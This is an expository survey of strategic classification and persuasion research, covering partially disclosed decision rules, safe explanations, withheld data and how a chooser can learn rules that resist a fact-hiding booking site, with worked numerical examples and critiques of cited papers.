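After the last announcement, each point gained within the six-point range raises an applicant's chance of passing by a sixth, which is worth 10/6 points of effort. An applicant who crams at all should therefore cram until she reaches 60, which is worthwhile only if she starts above 50. The board makes no mistakes, but the qualified applicants put in four times the effort they would have if they had known the mark. Those who already had more than 55 points crammed unnecessarily.

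Asking why the board chose this range wouldn't help them, because the same announcement would be best for any mark from 54 to 60. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for the top of the best range. If f is the true cut-off, b the highest mark that applicants think possible and w the effort that passing is worth, it is

d = min(b, max(h, f + w)).

Here that is min(62, max(55, 60)) = 60. The formula applies when the applicants' original range is narrower than w. With a wider range, no applicant would cram if the learner stayed silent, and the learner has to compare that result with the result from the best narrow range.

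The board could have achieved the same result by publishing a pass mark of 60. But no published mark will achieve this when even the strictest possible rule is too lenient. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, rescaled here to an exam marked out of 100, the true cut-off is 95 and passing is worth the effort of gaining 50 points. Even if the board announces a pass mark of 100, everyone above 50 will reach it, and 45 of every 100 applicants will pass when they should not.

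Now suppose applicants think the pass mark is 90 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The board's actual mark is 100, but it says only that the mark is one of the two. Applicants who score between 45 and 90 then aim for 90 and fail. Those between 90 and 95 don't think reaching 100 is worth the effort, so they also fail. Only those above 95 raise their scores to 100 and pass, so the board makes no mistakes.

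Although the announcement is true, 45 in 100 applicants raise their scores by an average of 22.5 points and still fail the exam. The board's accuracy depends on applicants holding a mostly wrong belief, and the model does not require their beliefs to be accurate. An applicant who knew the true cut-off could protect herself, because a board that wants to be accurate has no reason to set its mark below 95.

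Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimizes the number of qualified applicants who fail when a single score decides the outcome and the pass mark is no lower than the true cut-off. If the learner cares only about keeping unqualified applicants from passing, announcing nothing is never worse than full disclosure, but a partial announcement can be better than either.

Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, even with a single score. Suppose the board with a mark of 55 can add decoys to its announcement, which are marks too high for anyone to reach. If applicants put probability ρ on the mark of 55, they will make an effort of up to 10ρ points to reach it. The board wants exactly those above 50 to do so, so it needs ρ to be one half. It therefore has to find decoys whose prior probabilities add up to that of the real mark. This is the subset sum problem,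 which is NP-hard. If all n possible marks are equally likely, however, an algorithm finds the best announcement in time proportional to n³.

Applicants may also struggle to use what they learn. With n possible rules, an applicant has to decide which to try to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues suppose that she can look up the easiest way to satisfy any given set of rules. Even then, she may need on the order of 2ⁿ/√n lookups to find her best response when there are only two features. With twenty rules, that is about 234,000. If the rules are linear, she needs on the order of n² lookups, or about 400. She can also get close to her best response quickly if preparing for one test makes it easier to prepare for the next.

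### Applicants who prepare for the worst

Applicants may have no idea how likely each rule is. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that the learner announces a set Γ of possible rules, which must include the real one, and that applicants judge every option by its worst outcome:

Δ(x) = the y that maximises [the lowest h(y) for any h in Γ] − αc(x, y),

where α sets how much the cost matters. An applicant therefore changes her features only if she can be sure of passing whichever rule applies. The learner chooses its rule and the set together, within limits that a regulator imposes.

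In one of their examples, a firm announces that its coding interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. Suppose the firm has privately chosen algorithms, with a pass mark of 60, and each candidate is willing to gain up to ten points in total across the two topics. A candidate with 57 in algorithms and 56 in problem-solving prepares for both and passes. A candidate with 55 in algorithms and 20 in problem-solving would need 45 more points to be sure of passing, so she does nothing and fails. She would have needed only five more points if she had known the topic.

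The firm has therefore screened both candidates on two skills by testing only one. This works only for people who need to prepare, because a candidate who already has 65 in algorithms passes no matter how bad she is at problem-solving.

Unlike the applicants who aimed for 90, these cautious candidates never prepare for an interview and then fail it. But they may do unnecessary work or give up on a test they could have passed. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure the harm by the *social burden*, the average effort qualified people need to make sure they pass. For a given rule, adding possibilities to the announcement can only increase this burden. But a learner that is allowed to be vague may choose a different rule, so permitting more ambiguity doesn't always increase the burden.

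How much ambiguity helps the learner depends on which part of the rule the learner leaves vague. If applicants know how the score is calculated but not the exact pass mark, the effect is the same as making it harder for them to change their features, and the learner's highest achievable accuracy doesn't rise. Vagueness about how the score is calculated can raise that accuracy. Even if each possible rule has a straight boundary, the region that satisfies all of them can have corners, which lets the learner separate groups that no single straight line could.

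In a test on artificial data, a rule that ignored strategic behaviour was right 62.9 per cent of the time, and one that allowed for it under full disclosure was right 88.4 per cent. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 per cent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 per cent.

When the applicant knows only a range for each weight in the score, her plan has to satisfy all 2ᵈ combinations of extreme weights, where d is the number of features. The paper's algorithm finds the combination that is worst for her current plan, adjusts the plan to satisfy it, and repeats. In their main theorem, Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this finds the plan that satisfies every combination with the least effort. The algorithm could take exponentially many steps, but in their experiments it usually took about d or fewer.

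They also used census data on employment in Alabama, with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as they permitted more ambiguity, then levelled off because the learner stopped using the additional ambiguity. When they trained a rule for full disclosure and added ambiguity afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

Requiring a learner to include its real rule among those it announces is a weak constraint by itself. The learner could truthfully announce that it will use either its real rule or the exact opposite. No applicant could prepare for both, so nobody would respond.

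### Explanations that do no harm

A learner can also explain its rule to each person separately. *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car insurer. A customer submits her details and receives a provisional price with an explanation. She may then change her details, for instance by taking a driving course, before the insurer sets the final price.

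Suppose the course would cost her 150 dollars in fees and time and lower her premium by 100 dollars, but the insurer's simplified explanation implies a saving of 200. She takes the course expecting to gain 50 dollars and loses 50 instead. Vo and colleagues call a response *non-harmful* if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing.

Let g be the real price formula, f the simplified version that the customer sees and x₀ her current details. If the explanation is to be safe whatever her costs are, then

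f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

must hold for every change x that would really lower her price. In other words, the explanation must never exaggerate a saving. If the inequality holds for all possible changes, it also guarantees that she comes to no harm.

The insurer can avoid the problem by recommending one specific change and stating the price that would follow. The customer can then compare the saving with her own cost, and she would turn down the course. Vo and colleagues prove that a recommendation can produce any harmless response that another explanation could, provided that customers with the same details respond to the same explanation in the same way, so an insurer that wants to avoid harm loses nothing by giving only recommendations.

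In a simulation with 100 people, explanations that approximated the price formula around each person's current position left 49 per cent worse off. Recommendations harmed nobody, even though Vo and colleagues generated them at random. When they trained the price formula and the recommendations together in another simulation, the insurer's scaled prediction error was 0.0002, compared with 0.0123 when everyone received the same recommendation and 0.0241 when a fixed method produced the recommendations.

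However, "non-harmful" is a low standard, because it only requires that the customer end up no worse off than if she had done nothing. Suppose a course that costs her 80 dollars would save her 100, and a tracking device that costs her 20 would save her 90. An insurer that truthfully recommends the course without mentioning the device meets this standard, because she ends up 20 dollars better off, but the device would have left her 70 dollars better off.

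### Hiding data instead of changing it

An applicant who can't alter her record may still be able to leave part of it out. American colleges often ask for a score from at least one of the SAT and the ACT, and applicants who have taken both can send only the better score. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies how a college should decide when it can't tell applicants who withheld a score from those who took only one test.

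The problem arises only because some applicants didn't take both tests. If everyone took both, the college could reject any application with a missing score. But when some applicants may not have taken a test, a missing score doesn't prove that they did badly, just as the traveller could not assume the worst when the inspector might never have visited the hotel.

Suppose 40 applicants took only the ACT and did well, and 30 of them are suitable. Another 40 did well on the ACT but badly on the SAT, and only 8 of them are suitable. The college would like to accept the first group and reject the second, which would mean 10 + 8 = 18 mistakes. But the applicants with a bad SAT score would then leave it out, and the college would accept all 80 and make 42 mistakes. It does better to reject all 80, which means 38 mistakes. The 30 suitable applicants who took only the ACT are therefore rejected because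 applicants in the other group could hide their SAT scores.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule *truthful* if nobody can gain by leaving something out. Formally, f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is the record x with some entries missing. The college can limit itself to truthful rules, because any other rule can be replaced by a truthful one that gives every applicant the result she would have obtained by hiding data.

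If the college knows how common each kind of record is, it can find the best rule quickly by solving a minimum-cut problem. Each kind of record goes on the "accept" or the "reject" side, with a penalty equal to the mistakes this causes. An infinite penalty rules out any arrangement in which a rejected applicant could produce an accepted record by hiding something. As in Sher's case of foresight, the problem is easy because a complete record is the hardest one to fake. Anyone who could submit it could also submit every shorter version.

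With many features, this method can fit past data too closely. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore also show that every truthful rule works like a set of classifiers, each of which uses a fixed list of features and rejects anyone who lacks any of them. The applicant receives the most favourable decision, so revealing more data can't hurt her. Their *hill-climbing* method trains these classifiers one after another. A simpler method takes a weighted sum of the data, with no negative weights, and counts missing entries as zero, so an extra entry can't lower the score. On real data, hill-climbing was the most reliable method with few features, and the simple sum did best with many.

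In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026), a user with a private dataset decides what to report to a learner, which trains a model on the report. The user can invent data as well as hide it because the learner can't check the report. Neither side commits to anything.

Suppose a user's data would lead the learner to choose a number w, which it considers equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She would prefer w + b. If b is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has only two reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the learner responds with the averages, 0.15 and 0.65. A user whose true number is 0.25 wants 0.35. She reports "below 0.3" because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, so the learner can believe this vague report, though it could not believe an exact one. If b is 0.25 or more, no report can influence the learner.

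When the model has many parameters, finding the best report is NP-hard in general. If the part of the model on which the two sides disagree is independent of the rest, the learner can reveal the rest exactly and be vague only about the disputed part. Aryal and colleagues tried this on four real datasets with two kinds of model, varying the size of the conflict. In all eight combinations, users did better on average than users whom the learner ignored, but in seven of them the gain was smaller than its variation between trials.

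The table compares these games with Nair and colleagues' reversed game, in which a system hides facts about an item from a chooser who has already fixed her rule.

| Game | Who moves first | Who holds the hidden information | What they may change or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The learner publishes its rule | The applicant knows her original features | She may change her features at a cost |
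| Partly disclosed rule, with a prior | The learner fixes its rule, then announces a set of rules | The learner knows which rule is real | It may hide which rule is real but not exclude it; applicants may change their features at a cost |
| Partly disclosed rule, without a prior | The learner chooses its rule and the set together | The learner knows which rule is real | The same, within a regulator's limits |
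| Explained price | The insurer fixes its formula and how it explains it | The insurer knows the formula, and the customer knows her costs | The insurer may simplify the formula; the customer may change her details at a cost |
| Withheld test scores | The college fixes its rule | The applicant knows her full record | She may hide scores but not alter them |
| Reported training data | The user sends a report, without commitment on either side | The user knows her data | She may report anything |
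| Summary of an item | The chooser fixes her rule | The system knows all the facts | It may hide facts but not invent them |

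## Can a chooser learn to resist a strategic summariser?

In the three-hotel example, a traveller who committed first could calculate her best rule because she knew how common each kind of hotel was. Nair and colleagues study a chooser who doesn't know this and has to learn her rule from a record of past items, which lists all the facts about each item and whether it was worthwhile.

### Two payoffs and three choosers

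Let y be 1 if hotel x is worthwhile and −1 if it isn't, and let φₕ(x) be the page the site shows once it knows her rule h. For a hotel drawn at random, the payoffs are

chooser: the probability that h(φₕ(x)) = y

system: the probability that h(φₕ(x)) = 1.

The payoffs are the same as in the three-hotel example. If several true pages would all lead to a booking, it doesn't matter to either of them which page the site shows.

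Nair and colleagues compare three choosers. The *naive* one judges a hotel as if the page showed everything about it. This works well if the site is benevolent and picks facts that lead her to the right decision, but a strategic site can make her wrong almost every time. Suppose 98 hotels in 100 have a pool and a noisy bar and are poor. One has only a pool and is good, and one has only a bar and is poor. The page has room for one fact. She likes pools and dislikes bars, so the site shows her the pool at 99 hotels and she books them all. She is right about only two hotels, the good one and the one with only a bar.

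The *agnostic* chooser ignores the page. If clearly more than half of her past hotels were good, she books everything, and if clearly fewer were, she books nothing. When the record is too close to call, she tosses a coin. In this example she books nothing and is right 99 times in 100. In general, if a share μ of hotels is good, her payoff approaches the larger of μ and 1 − μ as her record of m past hotels grows, and the shortfall shrinks like 1/√m. The site can't manipulate her, but she also learns nothing from its pages, so she does no better than chance if half of all hotels are good.

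The *strategic* chooser expects the site to show whatever will get a booking, and looks for the rule that works best under those conditions.

### Folding the site's response into the rule

Normally, a learner tests a rule on past cases. Here a new rule would lead the site to show different pages, so the traveller can't test it on the old pages.

Nair and colleagues solve this problem by having her approve certain sets of k facts and book whenever a page contains one of them. Here k is the size of each approved set, not the length of the page, but a k above k₂ would be useless because no page could show that many facts. A site that wants the booking will show an approved set if the hotel has one, and can't show one without lying if it doesn't. She therefore books exactly those hotels that have an approved set among their facts, and she can test the rule on the full descriptions in her record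 without working out which pages the site would show.

In the formal version, every set z′ of at most k facts has a weight w(z′). Her rule for a page z is

h(z) = sign(Σ w(z′)), summed over the sets z′ contained in the page z,

and the hotels she ends up booking are those for which

f(x) = sign(Σ w(z′)), summed over the sets z′ contained in the whole hotel x,

is positive. Each approved set has a large positive weight and every other set has a weight between −1 and 0, so one approved set outweighs all the others together. The main structural theorem is that f has the same weights as h.

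She loses nothing by approving only sets of a single size, as long as every hotel has at least k facts. If she wants to approve "pool" on its own and also the pair "quiet" and "clean", she can replace "pool" with every pair that includes it. Any other rule for reading pages then leads to the same bookings as some list of equal-sized sets.

This also means that unfavourable facts have no effect. If she rejects every page that mentions a bar, the site will stop mentioning bars, so she can only demand favourable facts. Under such a rule, an extra fact never hurts a hotel's chances. Krishnaswamy and colleagues required the same property of a college's admission rule, but the college could hope to receive complete records, whereas a page with three places will always leave facts out.

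### The algorithm at work

For a given k, the learning algorithm lists every set of k facts that occurs in her past hotels. It removes any set that occurs in a poor hotel, because approving it would have led her to book that hotel. It approves the remaining sets, which occur only in good hotels. If any list of k-fact sets classifies all the past hotels correctly, this list does too.

Suppose 40 hotels in 100 are quiet and have a pool, 30 have a pool and a bar, and 30 are quiet and have a bar. Only the first kind is good. If the page has room for two facts, the chooser can judge hotels by pairs of facts. The algorithm rejects "pool, bar" and "quiet, bar" and approves "pool, quiet", so she books all 40 good hotels and no others.

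If the page has room for only one fact, no rule is perfect. She makes 40 mistakes if she books nothing and 60 if she books everything. Her best rule is to approve either "pool" or "quiet", but not both. If she approves "pool", the site shows it at all 70 hotels that have one, and she books the 40 good ones and 30 poor ones. The smaller page raises the site's bookings from 40 to 70, and all the extra bookings are for poor hotels.

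To include the other choosers, suppose the traveller values a pool at 2, quiet at 2 and a bar at −3. A naive traveller books any hotel whose page shows only a pool or only quiet, and every hotel has at least one of the two.

| Chooser | Exactly one fact: hotels booked | Right decisions | One or two facts: hotels booked | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Agnostic | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
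| Strategic, with the best rule | 70 | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| Strategic, with the algorithm | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A second place on the page doesn't help the naive traveller, because the site can leave it empty. If the site had to fill both places, she would see every fact about the hotel and be right every time. For a strategic traveller, the minimum length k₁ makes no difference. If she is looking for one fact and the page must show two, the site adds another fact and she ignores it.

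### When no rule is perfect

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the algorithm. With k = 1, it finds "pool", "quiet" and "bar" in poor hotels and strikes out all three. The traveller then makes 40 mistakes, while a better rule would make 30. She also books nothing, so a site that shortens its pages to get more bookings could lose all the bookings it had.

The algorithm's guarantee depends on *realisability*, the assumption that some list of k-fact sets classifies every hotel correctly. The algorithm can detect when a record violates this assumption, because some good hotel will then have no sets left. In the example, this happens to the hotels that are quiet and have a pool.

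A traveller can't judge each fact separately, because the site will use whichever approved fact a hotel has. If she approved every fact that occurs more often in good hotels than in poor ones, she would approve both having a pool and being quiet, since 40 of the 70 hotels with a pool are good, as are 40 of the 70 quiet ones. She would then book all 100 hotels and make 60 mistakes.

With three facts, she can try all eight possible lists. With 400 facts there are 2⁴⁰⁰ lists, and no fast method is likely to find a good one in every case. A rule that accepts an item if it has any fact on a list is called a monotone disjunction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, note that such rules are easy to learn when one of them fits the data perfectly. When none does, their method is the fastest known. For n facts, the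 number of examples and steps it needs grows like 2 to the power n^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The previous best exponent was n^(1/2).

Even that method wouldn't solve the traveller's problem. It may produce a rule that isn't a list of approved facts and that needs a hotel's full description, which she doesn't have when she books. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) suggests that requiring a list makes the task much harder. It proves that even if some list is right about 99 per cent of past hotels, finding one that is right about 51 per cent is NP-hard. The proof is for rules that accept a hotel when every fact on the list is true of it, but the result also covers rules that need only one of the facts to be true, if the facts can include absences such as "no pool". This is a worst-case result, and a real hotel catalogue may be much easier.

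Realisability also rules out some ordinary tastes. Suppose a second hotel has the same attractions as the one with builders next door, but no builders. Any true page for the second hotel would also be true of the first, so no rule can accept the second and reject the first, whatever k is. More generally, a perfect rule can't exist if every fact about some good hotel is also true of a poor one.

She could tell the two hotels apart if the page could also state that there is no building work nearby. She would then approve only sets that include this statement, which the site couldn't truthfully make about the first hotel. Truthfulness therefore protects her from a hidden defect only if the site can state that a hotel doesn't have the defect, and if the page has room for that statement alongside everything else she requires.

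### How much data and computing she needs

The algorithm's running time is proportional to m times the number of k-fact sets in one hotel. With sets of three and 200 facts per hotel, processing a record of 1,000 hotels takes about 1.3 billion steps, which a computer can do in minutes. With sets of ten, each hotel has about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets, and the method is impractical.

The amount of data needed depends on the number of facts in the whole catalogue. Nair and colleagues show that the rule with the fewest mistakes on the record is likely to have an error at most √(N log N / m) above that of the best rule of its kind, ignoring constants, where N is the number of possible k-fact sets. With 400 facts in the catalogue, N is 400 for single facts, 79,800 for pairs and about 10.6 million for sets of three.

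If a perfect rule exists, a standard result in learning theory implies that the chooser can be 95 per cent sure of an error below 10 per cent with a record of about 2,800 hotels for single facts, or about 553,000 for pairs. She may need far fewer in practice, because the result has to cover every possible catalogue. Still, few people have stayed in 2,800 hotels, so she would probably have to combine her record with those of people who share her tastes, or use software to do this.

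With too little data, the algorithm approves facts that are unrelated to a hotel's quality. Suppose one good hotel in her record happens to have a piano and none of the poor ones do. With k = 1, the algorithm approves "piano", and the site will show her the piano at every poor hotel that has one. Such errors are more likely with larger sets, because a hotel with 30 facts has 4,060 sets of three, and many of them may occur nowhere else in her record.

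### Do longer lists and longer pages help?

A larger k requires more data but allows her to express more complicated tastes. Let ℓ* be the smallest k for which some list matches her tastes perfectly. In the pool-and-quiet example, ℓ* is 2. If the page has room for ℓ* facts, she can in principle avoid all mistakes with k = ℓ*, and has no reason to use a larger k. If the page is shorter than that, the error of the best rule can only fall or stay the same as k rises towards k₂. (One of the paper's corollaries describes the error as increasing, but the inequality it states shows a decrease.)

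Nair and colleagues also argue that most of the gain comes from very small values of k. In their example, the catalogue has 400 facts, ten of which are special, and each item has 30 facts. Three quarters of the items with any special facts are good, and all other items are poor. Their rule for each k accepts items that have at least k special facts. According to their formula, the rule's error is 13.6 per cent for k = 1 and 4.2 per cent for k = 2.

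However, the formula counts only the poor items that the rule accepts. The rule for k = 2 also rejects every good item with exactly one special fact, and these make up another 28.3 per cent of all items, so its total error is 32.5 per cent. A chooser could bring the error back to 13.6 per cent by approving every pair that includes a special fact. The rule therefore isn't the best one for k = 2, and the example doesn't establish diminishing returns.

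They conjecture that the pattern holds more widely, but it can't hold for all tastes. Suppose every hotel has exactly three of the four facts "pool", "quiet", "clean" and "bar". The four possible kinds are equally common, and only the one without a bar is good. With k = 1, the traveller's best rule is to book nothing, so she misses the 25 good hotels in every 100. With k = 2, she could approve "pool, quiet", but she would then book 25 poor hotels along with the 25 good ones, which is still 25 mistakes. With k = 3, she makes no mistakes, so all of the gain comes from the third fact.

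The best page length for the site depends on what its customers want. Nair and colleagues conclude that a smaller maximum page length k₂ is better for the system in the worst case, because it forces the chooser to use a smaller k, but their proof relies on the same example and the same miscounted rule. A smaller page can help the site, as in the pool-and-quiet example, but in the four-fact example the site gets no bookings when the page has room for one fact and 25 when it has room for three.

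Nair and colleagues warn that even where a short page brings in more bookings, dissatisfied customers may leave for another site. They also point out that short pages are unfair to people with unusual tastes. A traveller who only wants a pool can protect herself on a page with one place, but someone who needs a lift, a quiet room and a kitchen cannot.

Some choosers may prefer to score a page instead of keeping a list. Suppose a traveller adds up the values of the facts shown and books if the total is above zero. Nair and colleagues show that she will book the same hotels as someone with a list of approved sets of k₁ facts, where k₁ is the smallest number the site must show. If the site may show a single fact, she books every hotel that has one thing she likes. Scoring works better when the site must show more facts, because the site then has to find a larger set with a positive total. The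 result holds for any scoring rule in which a set of facts is never worth more than the sum of its parts. It doesn't cover a traveller who insists on at least two attractive facts, since neither fact would be enough on its own.

### What the model leaves out

The traveller's record is a random sample of hotels, each with a complete description. In reality, she finds out about the builders by staying at a hotel, and she learns little about the hotels she passed over. If she books only when a page shows a pool, she never discovers what hotels without pools are like. If her first rule rejects every hotel, she adds nothing to her record.

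Later work on the original direction of the game indicates that a learner's regret can depend heavily on what it sees afterwards. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes models that represent the possible responses as a graph, linking each set of features to every set the person could present instead. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) measures how much harder such responses make learning, in terms of the largest number of alternatives anyone has. If the learner knows the graph and later sees the original features, both the data it needs and its regret grow by a factor of the logarithm of that number. If it sees only the altered features, the data it needs still depends on the logarithm, but its regret grows with the number itself.

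A site with 200 facts about a hotel can choose from about 1.3 million three-fact pages, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 14. These theorems are about people who alter their features, so they don't apply directly to a site that hides facts. But the difference between 14 and 1.3 million suggests that a traveller who never learned all the facts about a hotel could make many more mistakes before finding a good rule.

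*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) studies repeated decisions by a learner with even less information, who sees only the altered features and doesn't know exactly which alterations are possible. There may also be no perfect rule to learn. One of its ideas is a pessimistic graph, which includes every alteration that people can make and perhaps some that they can't. A traveller could similarly assume that a site can hide any fact, even if the law requires it to disclose some.

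The assumption that the system knows the chooser's rule may fit a booking site better than it fits the people in the original game. Podimata observes that people seldom fully know the rules by which others judge them, whereas a site may have millions of past clicks to learn from. But the traveller also depends on the site knowing her rule correctly. If the only summary on her list is "pool, quiet" and the site shows "pool, breakfast" for a quiet hotel, she turns down a hotel she would have liked.

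A yes-or-no decision is another simplification. A traveller with five acceptable hotels still has to choose one, and her list doesn't rank them. Guo and Spiess avoid this by having the chooser estimate the features themselves, but their system is designed to help her. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) allows more than two categories in the original direction of the game. Its learner is also unsure of its opponents' goals, so it prepares for a set of possible ones instead of assuming one known goal or the most damaging behaviour possible.

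Some systems are also designed to do more than win acceptance. The rental site in Nahum and colleagues' model hides features to spread demand, for the benefit of its users. A chooser who doesn't know whether a system is designed to help or mislead her needs a rule that works in both cases. *Merlin-Arthur classifiers*, which come from research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning models, use a similar idea. A classifier, Arthur, sees only some true features of each case, picked by either a helpful selector, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana.

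*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) shows why a helpful selector isn't enough to make the features informative. Suppose every picture in both classes contains a fish and a piece of fruit. Merlin, the helpful selector, can show the classifier, Arthur, the fish for one class and the fruit for the other. Arthur will be right every time, even though the presence of either object is no evidence of the class. The site uses the same kind of code when it signals a hotel's price by choosing between "no pool" and "no bar". Morgana, the adversarial selector, can break the code by showing Arthur the fish in a picture from the other class.

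If Morgana can almost never fool Arthur, and he is almost always right with Merlin's features, he can't be relying on such a code. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) summarises the two-class guarantee as meaning that, under these conditions, Merlin's features must determine the correct class for almost all of the data.

In Nair and colleagues' model, the site acts like Merlin when the hotel is good, looking for facts that will lead the traveller to the right decision, and like Morgana when the hotel is poor, looking for facts that will mislead her. A list of approved sets of facts is safe against the site in both roles if every set on it occurs only in good hotels, and it is useful to the traveller if every good hotel has at least one of those sets.

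## Why should anyone believe that the system keeps to its policy?

A traveller who reads a list of approved facts only has to trust that the facts are true. A "Recommended" badge requires more trust, because its meaning depends on the whole policy. In the one-hotel example, the site promised to give the badge to the 30 good hotels and to only 30 of the 70 poor ones. If the traveller believes this and books every hotel with a badge, the site can gain 40 more bookings by giving the badge to the other 40 poor hotels. If she expects the site to do this, she books nothing, because 70 of the 100 hotels with a badge would be poor.

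She cannot detect the departure from one page, because the badge looks the same under either policy. One bad stay doesn't reveal it either, because half of the badges go to poor hotels even under the announced policy. Even ten stays are weak evidence. If every hotel has a badge, she should expect three good stays in ten instead of five, but a site that follows its announced policy will also give her three or fewer about 17 per cent of the time.

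In the cheap talk model, the system can send any message and the chooser cannot check anything. Babichenko and colleagues point out that there is therefore always an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing. A site that wants every hotel booked can do no better than this equilibrium, because if a message led to a booking, the site would send it for all 100 hotels.

### Checking only the totals

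Many choosers can see how often a system uses each message, but not how it decides which message to send. Universities publish their grade distributions, for example, and anyone can count a rating agency's top ratings. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the system has nothing to gain from switching to another policy that uses each message equally often, given how the chooser responds to each message.

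A traveller who counts badges will notice if there are 100 instead of 60, but not if the site moves the badge from the 30 good hotels to 30 more poor ones, because the total is still 60. Whether a system gains from this swap depends on its payoffs. The table compares the booking site with two of Lin and Liu's examples, a school that grades students for employers and a dealer who grades used cars. In each case, 30 items in 100 are good, 60 receive a pass, and the chooser accepts an item if the chance that it is good is at least one half.

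| System | What it earns | Total if it keeps to the policy | Total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking site | 1 for any booking | 60 | 60 |
| School | 2 for placing an able student, 1 for a weaker one | 90 | 60 |
| Car dealer | 2 for any sale, 1 for keeping a good car | 120 | 150 |

Employers can rely on the school's grades because the school loses by swapping. The dealer gains by swapping, since she still sells 60 cars but keeps all the good ones, so buyers who foresee this buy nothing.

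No other grading policy would help the dealer. At least half of the cars with a grade that sells must be good. Since only 30 per cent of all cars are good, some poor cars must have a grade that doesn't sell. She can always swap the grades of one of those poor cars and a good car whose grade sells, and she gains 1 each time.

The general condition is called *cyclical monotonicity*. Let u(θ, a) be the system's payoff when an item of quality θ leads to action a. Then for any list of pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₙ, aₙ) that occur under the policy,

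u(θ₁, a₁) + u(θ₂, a₂) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(θ₁, a₂) + u(θ₂, a₃) + … + u(θₙ, a₁).

Moving the actions one place along the list must not raise the system's total. For the dealer, selling a good car and keeping a poor one brings 2 + 0 = 2, while the reverse brings 2 + 1 = 3, so her policy fails. For the school, the policy's actions bring 2 + 0 = 2 and the swapped actions bring 0 + 1 = 1, so its policy passes.

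The booking site passes only because it earns the same commission from good and poor hotels. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible if the system's payoff doesn't depend on quality, so a public count of badges would give this site as much as full commitment could. But if poor hotels paid a commission of 1.05 instead of 1, as hotels with trouble filling their rooms might, the site would gain 0.05 from each swap, and the traveller could learn nothing useful from any badge.

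When the chooser can only accept or reject, and both sides gain more from acceptance the better the item is, at least one of the system's best policies under full commitment is credible. This can fail when the chooser has more than two actions. Lin and Liu give an example with four actions in which persuasion would help a system with full commitment, but no credible policy does better than silence.

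*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) considers a different gap in commitment, where the system can choose how much of its evidence to disclose. It calls a belief credible if the system couldn't gain by disclosing more to a chooser who holds it. If the system always prefers more favourable beliefs, it is guaranteed an equilibrium with the full commitment payoff only if every belief its best policy produces is credible. The badge policy meets this condition. When the chooser is already going to book, the site gains nothing by disclosing more, and when she knows the hotel is poor, no further evidence will persuade her to book it. The site that earned √μ doesn't meet the condition, because its best policy was to disclose nothing, which unravels without commitment.

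### What other checks can find

A site could publish its code, or the instructions it gives to a language model that picks the facts. Readers might then find a line such as "leave out building work", which no single page would reveal. But they can't tell from the published version whether it is the one the site runs. The same code also produces different pages if someone changes the data, for example by relabelling building work as a minor detail.

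*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats releasing a language model as a commitment to a policy, because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, are fixed and training a new model is expensive. Users don't see the policy itself, but they know which product they are using and how it has answered them and others in the past. The paper adds that this assumption becomes less suitable as AI agents change more over time.

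An auditor can use logs to compare the pages that travellers saw with the full records. Suppose a site promises a noise warning for every hotel near building work, which covers 2 hotels in 100, but leaves out half of the warnings. One page in 100 is then wrong. An auditor who checks 100 random pages has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong page, and needs to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. If she checks only hotels whose records mention building work, she has a 97 per cent chance after five pages.

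This kind of audit can also detect the dealer's swap, if the auditor can judge the cars. It misses building work that nobody recorded. It also needs a precise policy to check against, and a promise to show "the most relevant facts" is too vague.

A link to the full record is the only one of these checks that works for a single page. A traveller who follows it can find the builders before she books, although she still won't know whether the site broke a promise by leaving them out. But she turned to the summary to avoid reading two hundred facts. In the earlier example, the builders made a booking worth −3 to her, on a scale where breakfast was worth 1. If 2 hotels in 100 have builders next door, reading the record gains her 0.06 on average, so she won't read it if the effort outweighs that gain. The site can therefore expect most travellers to miss a rare problem, unless those who read the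 record warn the others.

Repeated dealing can make a promise worth keeping even if nobody sees the policy. Suppose the site deals with 100 hotels in each round and earns 60 bookings if it keeps to the badge policy. If it cheats, it gets 100 bookings a round until travellers notice after n rounds, and none after that. If each round matters δ times as much to the site as the one before, it does better to keep its promise when

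60/(1 − δ) ≥ 100(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ), or δⁿ ≥ 0.4.

A δ of 0.4 is enough if travellers notice after one round, but δ must be at least 0.91 if they need ten. Lin and Liu mention research by Best and Quigley on when even coarse feedback about past cases can substitute for commitment. But travellers get feedback mainly on the hotels they book, so they could notice too many badges on poor hotels and still miss good hotels that were wrongly denied one.

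### Asking several systems

A chooser who can't check one system may be able to play several against each other. Collina and colleagues ask when a user can do as well with several systems that have different goals as with one that shares hers. Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a when the true state of affairs is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of system i. They require weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

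|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

No single system has to share her goals, as long as some weighted average of their goals comes close to hers.

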